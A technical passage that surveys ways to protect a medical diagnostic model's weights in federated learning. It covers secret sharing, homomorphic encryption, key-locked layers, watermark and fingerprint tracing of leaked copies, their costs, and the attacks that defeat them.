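Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini describe the standard solution, a Beaver triple. Before the calculation starts, the parties receive shares of two random numbers and their product:

| Number | First party's share | Second party's share | Total modulo 256 |
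|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, x | 200 | 93 | 37 |
| Input, y | 250 | 9 | 3 |
| Random number, a | 100 | 166 | 10 |
| Random number, b | 50 | 226 | 20 |
| Their product, c | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Each party announces its share of x − a and its share of y − b. Both can then work out the totals, E = 27 and F = 239. These reveal nothing about x or y because a and b are random. The product they want is

xy = EF + E·b + F·a + c

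Every secret on the right side of the equation is now either alone or multiplied by a number both parties know, so each party can compute its part privately. The first party gets 192, and the second, which also adds EF, gets 175. Their total is again 111 modulo 256.

Multiplying two secrets therefore requires the parties to exchange messages. They can batch all the multiplications in one layer of a network, but they have to wait for each other's messages before starting the next layer. Operations that involve comparisons, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need further methods.

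Trieu and colleagues also tested CrypTen, an MPC library from Meta. In their setup, the server owns the model and gives the other devices only secret shares of the weights. The user's input is also secret-shared. Unlike their FHE setup, this hides the model from the devices that help run it. The guarantee assumes the parties follow the protocol and at most one of them tries to learn the secrets.

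### When the clients decrypt the model

Many federated systems use HE only to combine the hospitals' updates. Each hospital encrypts its update, and the server averages the encrypted updates without decrypting them. Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues (2025), in *BlindFL*, point out that this hides the updates from the server but doesn't protect against a malicious client, because the clients decrypt the combined model. They worry that a client could use the model to reconstruct other people's data, but a client could also steal the model by simply keeping it.

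In their own system, a separate machine called a key distributor issues a new pair of keys for each round. It releases the public key at the start so that clients can encrypt their updates, and the private key once all the updates are in. Changing the keys every round makes it harder for clients to intercept and read one another's updates.

BlindFL also saves work by having each client send only part of its model. If the model has M blocks of weights, c clients take part, and the server wants at least p copies of each block, then each client sends

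N = ⌈M · p / c⌉

blocks, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 10 blocks, 20 hospitals and p = 4, each hospital uploads only 2 blocks, which also limits what the combined model reveals about any one hospital's data. But after every round the server sends all 10 blocks to every hospital, and every hospital has the key.

Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, use functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Here the function is a weighted sum of the clients' models. The server cannot read any single client's model, but it obtains the sum and returns it to the clients, so they end up with the model, as in BlindFL. They designed the system to work with one server because many HE systems need a trusted third party or two servers that do not collude.

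### Hiding the model from the server

EIFL, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the global model from the server. It uses the masks of secure aggregation, but the clients remove them from the total themselves:

1. The clients exchange public keys, then send one another encrypted pieces of their masking secrets, along with keys that the server cannot read.
2. Each client masks its trained model and uploads it. The server adds up the masked models and returns the total, still masked.
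3. Each client computes a check value from its own model, masks it and sends it to the others through the server.
4. The clients exchange the information needed to remove the masks, again encrypted so that the server cannot read it.
5. Each client removes the masks on its own machine and obtains the global model.

The check values let the clients detect whether the server has tampered with the total. The clients use the masked total to generate a list of random numbers. Each client multiplies these by its own weights and adds up the results to get its check value. Suppose the list is (2, 5) and two hospitals' models are (1, 3) and (4, 2). Their check values are 17 and 18, which add up to 35. The correct sum of the models, (5, 5), also gives 35. If the server had changed the sum to (6, 5), the result would be 37, and the hospitals would reject it.

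In a test with 20 clients and a model of 100,000 weights, each client needed about 2.1 seconds of computing per training round. Encrypting and decrypting the unmasking information together took 0.8 milliseconds of that, compared with about 27 seconds for the equivalent steps in an earlier system, VCD-FL. EIFL lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 97.4% on a set of handwritten digits, mainly because it rounds the weights.

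Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and their proof of secrecy does not cover clients that help the server. That is a strong assumption, because every client has a readable copy of the model and could pass it on. EIFL would suit twenty hospitals that jointly own a model and rent a server from a cloud firm. The diagnostic company needs the opposite, because EIFL would hide the model from its owner and give it to the hospitals.

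### Hiding the model from the clients

To train a model without reading it, a client needs a partner that holds the other share. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini compare their own system, FuSeFL, with two earlier designs. AriaNN-FL extends AriaNN, a method for training on secret-shared data and weights, to federated learning. WW-FL moves the training to outside servers. The three differ mainly in who holds the shares:

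| System | Who trains the model | What happens to a hospital's data | Who could recover the model by pooling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AriaNN-FL | Each client, together with the central server | The client keeps one share and sends the other to the server | The server and a client |
| WW-FL | Groups of outside servers | The client uploads shares of its whole dataset | The servers in a group |
| FuSeFL | Clients in pairs | The client keeps one share and sends the other to its partner | The two partners, or the two servers that combine updates |

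AriaNN-FL fits the diagnostic company surprisingly well. The company and a hospital each hold one share of the weights and one share of the hospital's data. Neither has a reason to hand over its shares, because the company wants to protect its model and the hospital its records. One hospital collects and averages the hospitals' shares of the updates while the company averages its own, and at the end they combine the two averages into a finished model.

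The disadvantage is that the company's server has to take part in every hospital's training. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini give the example of a server that can run 16 calculations at once and therefore has to train 64 clients in four batches. With 128 clients, it has to store 128 local models as well as the global one. These limits matter much less with 20 hospitals.

WW-FL requires less of the clients, which only upload their data. But all the shares of a hospital's data leave the hospital, and the outside servers could reconstruct the scans if they cooperated. Hospitals that joined a federated project because they could not hand over their data might therefore reject WW-FL.

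### How FuSeFL works

FuSeFL avoids the central bottleneck by having the clients train in pairs:

1. Two servers hold one share each of the global model. For every pair of hospitals, the first server sends its share to one hospital and the second server sends its share to the other.
2. Each hospital splits its data, keeps one share and sends the other to its partner. The two then train the model together, using AriaNN's method.
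3. Each hospital returns its share of the updated model to the server that sent the original.
4. The servers average the shares they receive. Averaging works on shares without any exchange of secrets, so neither server needs to see the model.
5. The first server puts the hospitals into new pairs for the next round.

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini tested FuSeFL on MNIST with small networks, running every participant on one computer. With 16 clients, its more accurate version reached 97.2% to 99.2% accuracy, against 96.4% to 99.0% for AriaNN-FL. They report that with about 16,000 clients, FuSeFL trained up to 13.5 times faster than AriaNN-FL and 9.5 times faster than WW-FL. Its communication took about twice as long as AriaNN-FL's and 32 times as long as WW-FL's. All the systems in the comparison use secret sharing, so the results do not show how much slower FuSeFL is than ordinary federated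 learning.

The system requires that the two servers not cooperate, that at least one of them be fully trustworthy, and that clients be honest-but-curious (also called "semi-honest"). Paired clients must also not pool their shares. To prevent pooling, the trusted server relays all messages between partners so that neither knows who the other is, and it avoids pairing clients with common owners or other close ties.

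Anonymity is weak protection against two hospitals that have already agreed to steal the model. After each round, they can add their shares together, and if the result is a working model, they were partners. With 20 hospitals paired at random, any two have a 1 in 19 chance of being partners in a given round, and about a 66% chance of being paired at least once in the last 20 rounds.

Colluding hospitals may not need to be partners. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini consider cooperation between clients from different pairs harmless. That is true if the servers split the model afresh for each pair, but the published steps do not mention doing so. If every pair received the same two shares, any two hospitals with different shares could add them and obtain the model. The servers could prevent this with little extra computation by choosing a new random number for each pair, adding it to one share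 and subtracting it from the other.

FuSeFL would still stop a single hospital from keeping the model, which ordinary federated learning cannot do. But the company would have to find an independent organisation to run one of the servers, and trust that no two of its twenty partners were working together.

### Scrambling the weights with a key

Some systems that lock a model with a secret key do not compute on encrypted weights at all. INFL, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics*, sends readable weights to the clients and trains them in the ordinary way. It changes the output of selected layers to

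y′ = α(Wx + b) + (1 − α)Δ

Here Wx + b is the layer's normal output, α is a fixed setting, and Δ is a list of extra numbers, one for each output. A small additional network generates Δ from the outputs' positions after a secret key shuffles them. The model learns to work with the shuffled order, so someone who has the weights but not the key gets the wrong Δ.

Zhang and colleagues tested INFL on classifying 1,207 samples by cancer type, using measurements of 9,101 proteins. INFL was slightly more accurate than ordinary federated averaging. The model produced no meaningful output when an attacker used a random key, and its accuracy fell sharply when the attacker removed the extra network.

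These tests cover an attacker who guesses the key or ignores it. A thief with some labelled samples has a better option, because Δ does not depend on the input and is therefore a fixed list of numbers for each layer. The two final layers of the cancer model have 32 and 15 outputs, so if INFL altered both, there would be 47 unknown numbers. The thief could retrain these as ordinary weights, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and would not need to find the key, which has far too many possible values to guess.

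The hospitals also need a key to train the model, so INFL is at best a defence against outsiders. With HE or secret sharing, someone who copies the protected weights gets only encrypted numbers or a random-looking share, with no readable model to repair.

### What the protection costs

Trieu and colleagues measured how long FHE and MPC take on small networks. One of their tasks was to classify heartbeats from recordings of 140 measurements each. They compared both methods with a model trained with DP-SGD, which runs at about the same speed as an unprotected one. FHE was roughly 1,000 times slower overall, but the gap was much wider for larger networks. With 70 simulated users and AlexNet, the largest network tested, the average response took:

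- 0.185 seconds with the DP model
- 77 seconds with MPC between three parties
- 3,102 seconds, or about 52 minutes, with FHE

Much of this was time spent waiting behind other users. Running the network once with FHE took about 11 minutes. They also estimated the energy for a single answer, in watt-hours:

| Method | LeNet-5 | SqueezeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP model, no encryption | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
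| MPC, two parties, 500 megabits per second | 0.0088 | 0.0296 | 0.3093 |
| MPC, three parties, 500 megabits per second | 0.0158 | 0.0519 | 0.4997 |
| FHE | 1.1168 | 13.1325 | 20.0167 |

Twenty watt-hours would run a 10-watt lamp for two hours. For AlexNet, that is about 18,000 times the energy the DP model needs.

MPC depends heavily on the network connection. Doubling the connection speed from 250 to 500 megabits per second cut AlexNet's response time by about 30%. For FHE, numerical precision matters more. The library accepted numbers of at most 8 bits, and going from 4 to 6 bits made AlexNet 7 to 9 times slower.

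The FHE figures are for encrypted inputs and readable weights, so the setup that Trieu and colleagues tested would not help a company that only wants to protect its weights. Encrypting both would probably take more computation, because the server would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other.

Large language models make the problem worse because they run once for every token they produce. Even if each token took no more time or energy than one run of this AlexNet, an answer of 500 tokens would take nearly four days with FHE and use 10 kilowatt-hours. With three-party MPC, it would take about three hours. Faster methods exist, and researchers are adapting secret sharing to language models (PriFFT, for example, uses it for fine-tuning). But a confidential GPU slows a language model by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent, so a company that wants to sell the model's answers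 at normal speed has a strong reason to accept the risks of a TEE.

A small diagnostic model is a more realistic candidate. If a hospital can wait a minute for a result, MPC may be fast enough.

### The answers are still readable

HE and MPC are useful only if the decrypted answer matches the ordinary model's answer. A rival who pays for diagnoses therefore gets the same information as before, and can still use the three queries to recover a two-weight model.

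Trieu and colleagues make the same point about larger models. They expect extraction from a model behind FHE or MPC to work as well as from an unprotected one, only more slowly, so they ran their model-stealing experiment only on models trained with differential privacy. At 11 minutes a query, one server would need more than a year to label 50,000 scans, but the company's real customers would also have to wait 11 minutes for each result.

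Encrypting the scans can even help a rival avoid notice, because the company can count a clinic's queries but cannot see whether they are ordinary scans or a search for the decision boundary. Trieu and colleagues recommend limiting access, slowing down heavy users or altering the answers, all of which a company can do without encryption.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of most homomorphic encryption (HE) depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE) and related problems, which mathematicians study as problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released new results on lattice cryptography, including an attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

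The attack needs a large quantum computer and applies to certain problems on structured lattices, in which a repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption faster and keys smaller. CIRG reports that the attack does not break NIST's current standards, which use such lattices. Against them, it would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers or for unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

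CIRG's assessment covers NIST's standards, so any implications for HE are inferred. Nobody can use the attack to decrypt a model today, but CIRG expects researchers to improve it. Practical HE schemes, including the one in BlindFL, mostly use structured lattices for speed, and some of the problems the attack covers belong to the same family. According to CIRG, the security of the affected systems against quantum computers grows much more slowly with their size than experts had believed. HE generally uses larger lattices than the NIST standards do, so the attack could become relevant to HE sooner.

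An attacker can also copy encrypted files now and wait for better methods. The company may not mind if someone decrypts its weights in 20 years, when the model will be obsolete, but a patient might still mind if someone decrypts a scan that a clinic sent to the service. Moving HE to unstructured lattices would avoid this particular attack, but would make HE, which is already slow, even slower.

Secret shares do not depend on lattices, because a single share is random and contains nothing to decrypt, but the systems around them still use ordinary cryptography. EIFL, for instance, creates its masks with an older kind of key exchange that a large quantum computer could break. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses are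 unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. A hospital network that uses secret sharing should therefore plan to move its key exchange to those standards, though the shares need no change.

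## Watermarks and tracing a leaked copy

Encrypted training is slow, and the owner of a machine may be able to defeat its secure hardware, so many federations will keep sending their clients readable weights. These federations cannot stop a client from copying the weights, but they may be able to catch the client afterwards. *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) separates ownership verification, which shows that a suspect model came from the federation, from traceability, which shows which client leaked it. Both rely on watermarks, which are hidden marks added to the model before it leaks.

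### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

A mark in the weights is a string of bits that only someone with a secret key can read. Suppose the key consists of two lists of random numbers, and the model has three weights set aside for marking. The owner multiplies the weights by the numbers in each list, adds up the results, and reads a positive total as 1 and a negative total as 0:

| Secret list | Weights (0.8, 1.2, 0.5) | Weights (0.9, 1.1, 0.5) |
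|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2) | 0.6, read as 1 | 0.8, read as 1 |
| (−2, 1, 1) | 0.1, read as 1 | −0.2, read as 0 |

If the owner wants the mark to be "10", the training program adds a penalty whenever a total has the wrong sign. This pushes the weights from the values in the middle column to those in the right-hand column. The owner needs a suspect model's weights to check it for the mark. An unrelated model matches each bit half the time, so the probability that it matches a 40-bit mark by chance is about one in a trillion.

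The owner can check for a watermark in a model's answers with only black-box access. The owner trains the model to give chosen wrong answers to a secret set of trigger inputs, then sends those inputs to the suspect service and counts how often the chosen answers come back. If there are ten possible answers and the owner picked them at random, an unrelated model will match about 10% of the time. But this kind of watermark usually shows only that the model is a copy, not which client leaked it.

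### FedIPR

In *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021), every client adds marks of both kinds during its own training. The server averages the clients' models as usual, so the global model contains all the marks. Any client can then show that it helped train the model without revealing its marks to the others.

The marks in the weights compete for space. Li and colleagues put them in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. If K clients each want N bits and these layers have M suitable weights, all the marks can fit when KN ≤ M. AlexNet, one of the image classifiers they tested, has 896 such weights, enough for 44 bits each for twenty hospitals. When the clients want more than that, Li and colleagues prove that some choice of weights still gets at least this share of the bits right:

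(KN + M) / 2KN

For example, if 10 clients each embed a 100-bit watermark, the model has to hold 1,000 bits. With 600 weights, 600 of those bits can be set correctly and about half of the other 400 will be correct by chance, so about 80% of the bits will be correct.

In tests with 5 to 20 clients, the marks in the weights were almost fully readable as long as the weights had room for them, and the models gave the chosen answer to about 98% to 99.9% of triggers. The marks lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also revealed two free riders, clients that had not trained the model. Honest clients' marks became readable within 30 rounds, while the free riders' marks were still read correctly only about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

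FedIPR can't show who leaked a model, because every client receives the same one. Shao and colleagues also object that a server can hardly monitor what clients embed, so a malicious client could add a harmful backdoor along with its watermark.

### FedTracker

Shao and colleagues therefore have the server add the marks. In each round:

1. The server combines the clients' updates. It needs only the total, so it can use secure aggregation.
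2. It adds a trigger mark, which is the same in every copy.
3. It makes a separate copy for each client and puts a different 128-bit mark, called a fingerprint, into the weights.
4. It sends each client its own copy.

The server has no training data, so it uses noisy artificial patterns as triggers. Training on these alone can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. WAFFLE, an earlier method, cut AlexNet's accuracy from about 86% to 30% when the network had normalisation layers. FedTracker freezes those layers while it adds the trigger watermark and avoids changes that would undo earlier training, which keeps the drop in accuracy within one percentage point.

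Limited space is a problem for FedIPR, which has to fit every client's mark into one model, but it helps FedTracker, where each copy should match only one client. FedTracker's fingerprints must therefore have more bits in total than there are weights to hold them, so that no single copy can match them all.

In tests with 10 to 50 clients and four image classifiers, the models gave the chosen answer to 81% to 99.9% of triggers, and FedTracker traced every copy to the right client. With 30 clients and a network called ResNet-18, counting matching bits identified the right client for only 23% of copies, whereas FedTracker's score, which also uses how far each total is from zero, identified the right client for all of them.

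A fingerprint shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, so if an intruder steals the model from one hospital, the fingerprint will point to that hospital. The server knows all the fingerprints and could frame a client, but Shao and colleagues assume it is honest. Their tracing procedure always names the client with the highest score, so a company using it should require a minimum score before accusing anyone.

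### Trying to remove the marks

A thief might fine-tune the stolen model on new data or prune it, which means deleting the parts that contribute least. After 50 passes of fine-tuning, FedIPR's marks in the normalisation layers were still 100% readable and over 90% of its triggers still worked. Marks that Li and colleagues put in the convolution layers faded badly. Over 90% of the triggers also still worked after pruning, as long as less than 60% of the network was removed.

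FedTracker's fingerprints hardly changed over 30 passes of fine-tuning. When a simulated thief embedded a second fingerprint on top, the typical score fell to about 0.7, but the method still traced all 50 copies. Its trigger mark was less durable:

| Attack | Triggers still working, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 | 84%, 84% | 80.1%, 80.0% |
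| Neural Cleanse, a program that removes backdoors | 96%, 77% | 84.0%, 79.7% |
| Pruning outside the normalisation layers, clients with similar data | 100%, 83% | 89.7%, 84.4% |
| Pruning outside the normalisation layers, clients with very different data | 84%, 52% | 83.7%, 81.1% |

The pruning rows compare removing 5% with removing 50%. In the last row, the thief loses less than three points of accuracy and removes over a third of the trigger mark. The remaining 52 matches out of 100 are still far more than the ten expected by chance.

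These results are encouraging, but the attacks tested were fairly simple. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, cite research showing that attackers can remove trigger marks. Shao and colleagues did not test what happens when clients pool their copies. In FedTracker, the copies the server sends out each round differ only in the weights that hold the fingerprints, so two hospitals could compare theirs to find which weights to average or retrain.

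The removal tests for FedIPR and FedTracker do not include distillation either, so they give no survival rate for it. A surrogate has new weights, so a mark in the original weights does not carry over. The surrogate may not learn the trigger answers either if the thief trains it only on ordinary scans. Szyller and Asokan mention watermarks designed to pass into a surrogate. A fingerprint would still not help against a rival that only bought diagnoses, because the rival never received a marked copy.

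### Proving the theft

Watermarks are useful only once the company suspects a particular model. If a thief uses the model privately, the company may never find it. If the thief sells diagnoses, the company can buy some and submit its triggers as the inputs. But FedTracker's triggers are noise patterns, and a service that rejects anything that doesn't look like a scan would block them. The company needs the model's weights to read a fingerprint, and it may need a court order to get them.

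The company must then convince someone else that the model is its own. Li, Wang and Liew (2021) point out in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* that most research deals with embedding watermarks and neglects the procedure for proving ownership. A thief can add a watermark too, so a judge may have to decide which of two marks came first. The company could prepare for this by depositing its secret key with a trusted third party before training begins.

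İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoP*, list the need for such a third party among the drawbacks of watermarks, along with the need for access to the model, the possible loss of accuracy, and the risk that noise will make a mark unreadable. They replace the watermark with a proof of participation:

1. After a round of training, the clients that took part jointly sign the new model. The signature is valid only if enough of them contribute.
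2. The server gives these clients a secret number. It gives the firm that will run the model a way to recognise that secret without learning it.
3. To prove later that it took part, a client sends the firm a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The firm compares this with the hash of its own model.
4. If they match, the client shows the signature and proves that it knows the secret.

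The firm learns that it is dealing with a participant, but not which one. The proof took 0.06 seconds. İşler and colleagues report 0.97 seconds of extra time per round with 100 clients, but in their detailed results that figure is the server's time for secure aggregation. The signatures took only about 0.4 seconds.

FedPoP would help a hospital claim its share of the revenue, or ask a firm to remove its data's influence from a model. It is a poor defence against theft because the firm has to cooperate, and changing a single weight changes the model's hash. It also keeps clients anonymous, so it cannot trace a leak.

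### Watermarks and differential privacy

Differential privacy may weaken a model's watermark. The model has to memorise the watermark's triggers, since nothing else in the data explains their wrong answers, and DP-SGD is designed to prevent a model from relying that heavily on a few examples.

Szyller and Asokan tested three ways of proving ownership in combination with DP-SGD, and with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. Besides triggers, they tested radioactive data, in which the owner subtly alters some training images and later checks whether a suspect model fits the altered versions better. They also tested dataset inference, which adds no mark and looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Three of the six pairs conflicted:

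| Proof of ownership | With DP-SGD | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Conflict: most triggers stop working | Conflict: triggers work, but the model resists attacks less well |
| Radioactive data | Weaker, but still works | Conflict: the mark disappears |
| Dataset inference | Still works | Still works |

For triggers and DP-SGD, they used 100 triggers, ε = 3 and three standard image collections. They also tried a repair, in which DP-SGD applied only to the real training data and the model learned the triggers by ordinary training. The share of triggers that worked was:

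| Collection | No DP-SGD | DP-SGD on everything | DP-SGD on the real data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97% | 36% | 97% |
| FMNIST (clothes) | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 97% | 12% | 67% |

Szyller and Asokan count a fall of more than 30 points as a conflict. By that standard the mark failed on all three collections, but on two of them it could still be good evidence. An unrelated model would match 30 or more of 100 random labels only about once in 40 million tries. On CIFAR-10 there were only 12 matches, and an unrelated model would have about a 30% chance of getting at least that many, so the mark proves nothing there. That private model was also right on only 38% of photographs, so few people would want to steal it. Weakening the privacy guarantee did not help, as fewer than half of the triggers worked at any ε Szyller and Asokan tried.

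The repair works much better, but Szyller and Asokan question whether the resulting model still counts as differentially private. It should still be differentially private for the patients if the triggers are unrelated to their records, because training on such triggers only processes the weights further, which cannot weaken the guarantee. FedTracker's artificial patterns meet this condition, but FedIPR's triggers do not, because Li and colleagues make them by altering real training images. A hospital that trained on FedIPR's triggers without DP-SGD would be training on its patients' scans without protection.

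Li and colleagues also tested FedIPR with privacy noise, and at least 91% of each mark survived. This result is consistent with the conflict between differential privacy and watermarking, because they added the noise to each client's finished model, where it did not limit what the model learned from any one trigger. They also report the noise's standard deviation instead of an ε, so the privacy guarantee is hard to compare.

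A later method, *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), identifies a copied model without triggers, by what the model reveals about its training data. The paper reports that this works about as well on differentially private models that remain useful as on non-private ones. That supports the result for dataset inference, but does not show that triggers are reliable. VeriDIP relies on the leakage that differential privacy limits, so a strict enough guarantee should make it fail.

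Ownership tests based on training data can also flag independently trained models as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a model on each. Dataset inference, one such test, wrongly identified one model as a stolen copy of the other with high confidence. Chest scans from different hospitals can look very similar, so a rival that trained a model on its own scans might face the same false accusation.
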